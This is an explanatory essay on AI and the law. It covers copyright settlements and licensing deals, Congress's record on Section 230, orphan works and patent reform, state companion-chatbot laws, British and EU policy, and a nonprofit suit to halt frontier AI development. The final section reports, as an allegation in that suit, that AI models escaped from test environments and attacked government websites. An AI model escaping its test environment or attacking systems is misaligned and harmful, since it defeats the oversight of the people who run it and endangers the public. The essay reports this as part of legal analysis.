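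Settlement amounts can also mislead, because they depend more on the rules about damages than on the harm. Anthropic's payment reflected statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. When Anthropic downloaded a book instead of buying it, the author probably lost no more than the royalty on one copy. If the owner had not registered the book in time to claim statutory damages, the same download would have cost Anthropic very little. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) says the value of any single work in a huge training set is often close to zero.

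A penalty larger than the loss can still be sensible, because many infringers are never caught. But it deters only companies that can pay it. Anthropic could afford its settlement, while Ross blamed the cost of its lawsuit when it shut down. A small developer can buy some certainty with licences, but they are expensive. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker kept by a public relations firm, puts mid-sized deals with publishers at $5 million to $25 million a year. Ten of them would cost the start-up $50 million to $250 million a year. It might abandon the model, or it might copy everything and risk a lawsuit, because if a $10 million judgment would bankrupt it, a $1 billion one would be little worse.

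Copyright owners can also sue in many places. A map by ChatGPT Is Eating the World shows 97 US copyright suits against AI companies in March 2026, spread over nine federal districts in seven circuits, so the rules could differ beyond New York and California. Canadian publishers also sued Anthropic in October 2026, according to Everything-PR, so the number of legal systems involved is growing.

### How licences can change the law

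AI companies have been signing more licences despite the uncertainty. Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026) counted 91 public deals by June 2026. It recorded 12 new deals in 2023, 28 in 2024 and fewer in 2025, and projected 36 for 2026. Logue's *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (2026) also counted more than 90. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Academic publishers also sell licences. Quartz (2026) reports that Wiley made two AI deals worth $44 million in total.

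Each licence the start-up buys only to be safe would give copyright owners more evidence of a market, the problem that came up in the *Ross* appeal. Gibson called this process "doctrinal feedback" in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). His example is a documentary maker who films a homeless man singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. She may well have a fair use defence, but she buys a licence because a lawsuit could stop the film. If enough film-makers do the same, the defence gets weaker for all of them. In *Rights Accretion Redux* (2020), Gibson gives an illustration in which the chance of winning falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent within a few years.

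Gibson also corrected his theory there. He had put too much weight on caution, because a company that is indifferent to risk may also prefer a licence. If a licence costs $50,000, defending a suit costs $100,000, and losing costs another $500,000, a company with an 80 per cent chance of winning can expect to pay $200,000 to fight, so it buys the licence. If its chance of winning falls to 20 per cent, the expected cost rises to $500,000, and the owner can charge much more for the licence.

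Gibson also thought that users could not organise against the process. Documentary makers did, by publishing a statement of best practices in fair use and persuading their insurers to accept it. AI developers have not needed to cooperate in this way, because most of them copied first and bought licences later, if at all. Their willingness to take much more risk than Gibson's film-maker has slowed the feedback.

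Copyright owners are nevertheless using the licences as he predicted. In its brief in the OpenAI suits, the Copyright Alliance argues that a robust market for AI training licences exists and that courts should count harm to that market. Its examples include Amazon's deal with the New York Times and record companies' agreements with Stability AI. Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost training fees, which breaks the loop as far as their reasoning extends, but Bibas's approach keeps it going.

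The kind of licence should matter when judges weigh fair use. By Media and the Machine's count, deals that give AI companies live access to content, or require them to credit it, rose from 2 in 2023 to 18 in 2025, with 34 projected for 2026. Payment for current news is weak evidence of a market for training on old articles. If judges distinguish between the two, the growth in licensing will do less to narrow fair use for training.

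### Law, publicity and commerce

It is hard to tell how much of the licensing comes from legal risk. If fear of liability for training were the main cause, deals should have become rarer after June 2025, when Anthropic and Meta won on fair use. The dip in 2025 might reflect that, but a yearly count can't show whether the dip came after the rulings. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon signed deals with publishers in the second half of the year, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* (2025). Meta's December agreements with CNN, Fox News and others supplied real-time content for its AI assistant.

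Companies will also pay for text that they can legally copy for free. *Wikimedia Foundation Strikes Deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity* reports that Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity have become enterprise partners of the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles, so these companies are presumably paying for a fast and reliable feed. Google became a partner in 2022, before the wave of lawsuits over AI training.

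Some lawsuits have led to deals. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and ended the suit with a licence in May 2026. News Corp, the New York Times and Reddit each license material to one AI company while suing another. In November 2026 News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said that if AI companies would not pay, "we'll sue you". Rob Kelly, who runs Media and the Machine, thinks OpenAI spends heavily on licences partly to reduce its legal risk and partly because it will need publishers' cooperation later.

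By contrast, publicity and regulators probably influenced Character Technologies' ban on minors more than any ruling did. Warnings to investors are weak evidence that the law has changed what companies do. A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose its material risks, but it can warn about copyright suits without changing how it trains its models.

Anthropic's decision to buy printed books when it already had pirated ones is the clearest example of the law affecting a developer's conduct. It bought them before any court had ruled on training a generative model, so the threat of liability, rather than a precedent, led to the change.

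## What legislators have done with the questions that courts left open

Judges who decline to settle a question about a new technology often say that legislators should do it. Judge Chin left the question of orphan books to Congress, the court in Moore left it to California's legislature to decide whether scientists must check donors' consent, and Justice Kagan suggested that any change to Section 230 was a job for Congress. Congress once reversed an unwelcome internet ruling in less than nine months, but it has debated orphan works and patent eligibility for years without passing a bill on either.

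### The ruling that produced Section 230

In October 1994, an anonymous user of Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, wrote on its financial bulletin board that the brokerage Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. A federal judge had already ruled that a rival service, CompuServe, was not liable for posts it did not review, much as a bookshop is not liable for every book it stocks. But Prodigy promoted itself as a family service, screened posts for offensive words and had "board leaders" who could delete them. In May 1995, Justice Stuart Ain, a New York trial judge, held that this made Prodigy a publisher, as responsible for its users' posts as a newspaper is for its letters page.

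The two rulings together meant that a service was safest if it moderated nothing. In June, Chris Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to remove that incentive. The House adopted it in August by 420 votes to 4, as an amendment to a large telecommunications bill, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. The report accompanying the final text listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the specific purposes of what became Section 230.

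Ain's decision bound no other court, and the dispute settled before any appeal. Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit in October 1995 after Prodigy expressed regret. Prodigy asked Ain to withdraw his ruling, and the brokerage did not object, but he refused because he thought such a new area of law needed precedent. Enough people found this one trial judge's ruling alarming that Congress passed a statute in response.

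Congress wrote Section 230 quickly, with bulletin boards in mind, and did not say whether a service was still protected once it knew that a post was defamatory. In 1997 the Fourth Circuit decided that it was, and other courts followed. Later disputes over recommendations arose from that broad reading.

### Two reforms that stalled

The orphan works bills would have let people use a work if they had searched diligently for its copyright owner without finding one. If the owner later appeared, the user would owe reasonable compensation instead of statutory damages. The Copyright Office proposed this in 2006. The House bill of that year failed, and in September 2008 the Senate passed a version without opposition, but the House did not vote on it. Photographers and illustrators had campaigned against the bills because their pictures often circulate without a name attached, so many of their works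 could be mistaken for orphan works.

A month after the Senate vote, Google and the authors announced a settlement that would have dealt with orphan books by private agreement. By the time Chin rejected it in 2011 and pointed back to Congress, demand for a law had weakened, and the courts soon weakened it further. In January 2013, after a trial judge had ruled for the digital library HathiTrust, the main American library associations told the Copyright Office that they no longer needed legislation to make appropriate use of orphan works. The Office recommended a law again in 2015, but nothing passed. The libraries had stopped lobbying because fair use gave them enough of what they wanted, and nobody lobbied for readers who wanted to buy the books.

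Supporters and opponents of changing patent eligibility law have both stayed organised. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act would replace the exceptions that judges have created, including the one applied in *Myriad*, with a list written by Congress. This is the fourth Congress with a version of the bill, according to *Is the 4th Time a Charm?* (Donaldson, 2026). At one point all twelve sitting judges of the Federal Circuit had publicly criticised the state of the law, yet the Supreme Court has turned down several recent requests to clarify it. The full Senate Judiciary Committee held its first hearing on the bill in July 2026. Andrei Iancu, a former director of the Patent Office, had already testified to its subcommittee in January 2024 and October 2025 (Iancu, 2026, *Testimony of Andrei Iancu*).

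A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) summarises the evidence at that hearing. Iancu said investment in diagnostics had fallen by more than $9 billion after the Mayo decision. J. John Lee, speaking for a technology trade association, replied that the Federal Circuit upheld 85.3 per cent of trial courts' eligibility rulings between 2012 and 2023, so the law could not be as unpredictable as its critics claim. He added that the limits on eligibility guard against abusive suits by firms that make their money from enforcing patents. An affirmance rate is imperfect evidence of predictability, since trial and appeals judges might agree while investors still guess wrong. Lee's second point better explains the deadlock. The rulings that hurt diagnostics companies also protect technology companies from such suits, so their trade association argued against the bill in its present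 form.

Witnesses also disagreed about whether the bill would keep the Myriad ruling. Crouch (2025) wrote in *PERA 2025* that it would effectively overturn Myriad, while Sue Peschin, who runs a charity for research on ageing, told senators that it was meant to write Myriad into the statute. The text supports both readings, because it bars patents on an unmodified human gene, even an isolated one, but according to Donaldson it does not treat a gene as unmodified once someone has purified or enriched it. Dr Debra Leonard, a pathologist, objected that every genetic test purifies and enriches DNA, so the exclusion would have no effect. If Congress passed the bill in this form, courts would again have to settle the question by deciding which clause prevails.

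The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said members were still "studying and trying to understand" the bill. At least two of the bill's champions are leaving Congress.

### Why Prodigy was different

Ain's ruling punished a company for removing offensive posts, which made it easy to explain and hard to defend. Online services all wanted the same change, and that change cost the government nothing. The likely losers were people whom strangers might defame, and they had no trade association. The amendment could also be added to the telecommunications bill, which was already going through Congress.

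There was no comparable ruling on orphan works, and the Myriad decision was unanimous and welcomed by many doctors and patients. An organised group also stood to lose from each reform. Judges' criticism of the existing law, including that of the twelve Federal Circuit judges, did not overcome these obstacles.

These are only three examples, and Congress has changed since 1996. Matthew Christiansen and the law professor William Eskridge found that Congress overrode the Supreme Court's readings of statutes far less often after 1998, so timing may account for some of the difference between Prodigy and Myriad. Cox v. Sony is a current test of the explanation. In that 2026 decision, the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold internet providers responsible for their customers' piracy. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, told senators in May that the decision left "a bit of a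 hole in the law". The ruling is clear, but providers like it, so if the explanation is right, Congress will not fill the hole quickly.

### Congress and AI

Three proposals in Congress would make AI developers liable for training on some or all copyrighted material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), updated on 17 November. They are the COPIED Media Act, the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act and a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn. Two other bills would not change fair use. The CLEAR Act would require developers to disclose to the Copyright Office the copyrighted works they used, and the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

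The TRAIN Act would help with gathering evidence, the point at which several lawsuits have failed. Two Democrats and two Republicans sponsor it in the Senate, and actors' and authors' groups support it, but it still has not passed. Giella (2026) reports in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that the Congress that meets in January 2027 will now decide whether to legislate or leave the matter to the courts. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

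Other bills address questions raised in the chatbot cases. In June 2023, a month after the Gonzalez decision, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed taking generative AI out of Section 230. That December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill without a formal vote, but Senator Ted Cruz objected. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law. Judge Conway had ruled only provisionally on the product question in Garcia four months earlier. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions.

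In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, give the government power to block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before November's elections was a weak one on electricity costs. The Democrats then won control of Congress, which may improve the prospects for regulation, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

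### What the states did, and the attempts to stop them

States have moved faster on companion chatbots. California's law was signed in October 2025, less than a year after Megan Garcia, who campaigned for it, sued Character Technologies. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also provide a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is higher. Also in October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for children.

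New York had already passed a law on companion chatbots when Connecticut followed in May 2026. Connecticut's act also covers whistleblowers and AI in hiring, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut's AI Responsibility Act* (2026). These statutes require specific precautions, which is what a developer needs to know, but they do not settle whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is speech. A company could still challenge them under the First Amendment, and a court would then face the speech question.

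The complaint, the publicity and the parents' testimony prompted the California law without a final judgment. Conway's order came while the bill was before the legislature and decided only that the suit could continue. This fits the Prodigy pattern better than the idea that courts hand questions back to legislators. Legislators responded to a vivid harm with a rule that companies could afford, and the costlier version failed.

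States cannot change copyright law, which is federal, but they can require disclosure. A California law has required AI developers to publish summaries of their training data since January 2026.

Republicans in Congress have tried repeatedly to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported another attempt that November. After that stalled too, President Trump signed an executive order in December that set up a Justice Department group to challenge state laws in court and told advisers to draft recommendations for Congress. The recommendations, published in March 2026, call for overriding certain state laws, according to *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations* (Mayer Brown, 2026). In June a bipartisan House draft proposed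 a three-year override (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Overriding state AI laws would matter most if Congress put nothing in their place. A developer would then lose its clearest instructions on companion chatbots, and families could rely only on whatever injury claims survived. Trump's order told his advisers not to propose overriding state child safety laws, so the laws on companion chatbots are probably safer than others.

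### Britain asked for reports

In December 2024 the British government proposed allowing AI training on copyrighted works unless the owner opted out. More than 11,500 people and organisations replied. Among those who chose between the options in the online survey, 88 per cent wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case, and 3 per cent backed the government's proposal.

Parliament was then considering what became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which mostly concerned other matters. The House of Lords voted several times for amendments by Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, to make developers disclose the works they had used. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed them each time. The two houses finally agreed to require ministers to publish, within nine months, an assessment of the economic effects of the options and a report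 on issues including disclosure, licensing and enforcement.

The Act that creative industries had hoped would contain a rule led instead to two reports, published in March 2026. The government said it no longer had a preferred option and would not change copyright law until it was confident that reform would work. The court had also left the question open in November 2025, because Getty had abandoned its training claim. A developer that wants to train a model in Britain has no ruling and no statute written for AI, and has to rely on the 1988 Act, which allows copying for computer analysis only for non-commercial research.

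Neglect alone does not explain this. Ministers had offered developers a concession but found almost no public support for it, and they could not impose the opposite rule without discouraging the AI investment they wanted. Both sides could lobby effectively, as in the patent dispute, and ministers could publish a report without offending either.

### The European Union legislated before chatbots

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, adopted before the question became widely known, created two exceptions for text and data mining. One covers research organisations and cultural institutions, and owners cannot opt out of it. The other covers anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies, unless the owner has reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For online material, this means a machine-readable reservation.

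Legislators were not thinking of systems that write novels, and some authors' groups argue that the exception never covered such systems. Advocate General Szpunar thinks it generally does. The AI Act of 2024 supports his view, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting the opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training data. An explanatory passage in the Act adds that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. That would close the gap the Getty case exposed, but such passages are not binding on their own.

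Courts have still had to interpret the rules that legislators wrote. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit whose list of links the developers of Stable Diffusion used, for downloading one of his pictures from an agency's website. The site's terms prohibited automated copying in ordinary English. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but remarked that such a sentence might count as a machine-readable opt-out, since AI can now read. The appeals court ruled for LAION again in December 2025, but found that the sentence was not machine-readable, because the technology of 2021, when LAION copied the picture, could not reliably have understood it. By that reasoning, the same words could be a valid opt-out today.

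The opt-out also has practical weaknesses. It does not remove a work from a model that has already trained on it, and a photographer who reserves rights on one website cannot control copies that other people post elsewhere. Still, developers in Europe know the default rule and what to look for, while their American competitors do not.

### Waiting for each other

Lawmakers often cite pending lawsuits as a reason not to act. A background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described more than 50 suits as "seeking to establish clearer legal boundaries". The White House's March recommendations went further, stating that training is lawful, that the courts should resolve the issue, and that Congress should do nothing to influence the result. Although the administration asked Congress to stay neutral, the Justice Department backed OpenAI's defence before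 Judge Stein in September. If Stein accepts that defence, developers will get the rule they want without a vote in Congress.

Perlmutter made a more principled case for waiting. She told the senators that legislation on training might be premature until fair use proved inadequate, partly because a workable law would be so hard to draft (Donaldson, 2026, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*). Senator Thom Tillis, who also sponsors the patent bill, answered that if Congress waited, copyright could end up like patent eligibility, where judges have set a standard that Congress never intended.

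The patent history supports Tillis's view. Once courts have ruled, the winners organise around the ruling, and Congress has to take something from them to change it. Perlmutter is right about the drafting, since no current bill specifies how much market dilution is too much. But her argument applies only to fair use. A disclosure rule makes sense whichever side wins in court, and evidence about training data would also improve the rulings that Congress says it is waiting for.

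Companies use the lawsuits and the prospect of legislation in a similar way. In 2023 OpenAI urged the Copyright Office to be cautious about recommending new laws that might prove premature. When Florida asked a judge in September 2026 to restrict OpenAI's development of new models, a company spokesman said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI had paused training its most capable models by then. Each position is reasonable on its own, but together they would leave the decision with neither legislators nor courts for now, which suits a company that can carry on in the meantime. Copyright owners also sue and lobby at the same time, but delay hurts them more because developers keep training while they wait.

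Judges and Congress can also defer to each other on the same question, judges because Congress has better information and democratic authority, and Congress because judges are already hearing the evidence. The Congressional Research Service lists "wait-and-see" among the options for Congress but does not say how many court decisions would be enough.

### A suit to halt frontier development

Legislators have not stopped companies from developing the most advanced AI models. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups sued in California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from doing so. The plaintiffs were Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026).

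The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and lets a judge order a company to stop them. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to the public's enjoyment of its rights. They cite models that escaped from test environments and attacked government websites, and warnings from the companies' own chief executives. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and developing superintelligence.

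The court might never reach the main question, for several reasons. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). This may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on a similar basis. California judges can also decline to issue an order under the law if it would require them to do a regulator's job or decide complex economic policy, and the defendants will surely raise this. The groups can answer that judges usually decline to leave the matter to an existing agency, and no agency licenses AI models.

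Courts have split over using public nuisance in this way. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought such policy belonged to the other branches of government. Public officials brought both suits over products already sold and harm already done. The non-profits want to prevent a future harm, which is harder to prove.

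An order would also have to cover what a statute would, including which models are too advanced, who inspects them and when work could resume. Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida has a pending motion asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The eight states that sued in October want OpenAI to stop developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, but there is no agreed test for that.

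The argument for using the courts is that legislators have had years to act and nuisance law has always covered hazards no statute foresaw. However, a judge hears only the evidence the parties bring, and an order against five companies would not bind their competitors abroad. The suit is more likely to add pressure for legislation, as Garcia's did, than to end in a halt. If a judge did order a halt, the result would resemble *Stratton Oakmont*, a single trial ruling that the whole industry wanted undone. Congress would then have a strong reason to act quickly, but who was lobbying would determine whether it replaced the order with a safety law or simply canceled it.
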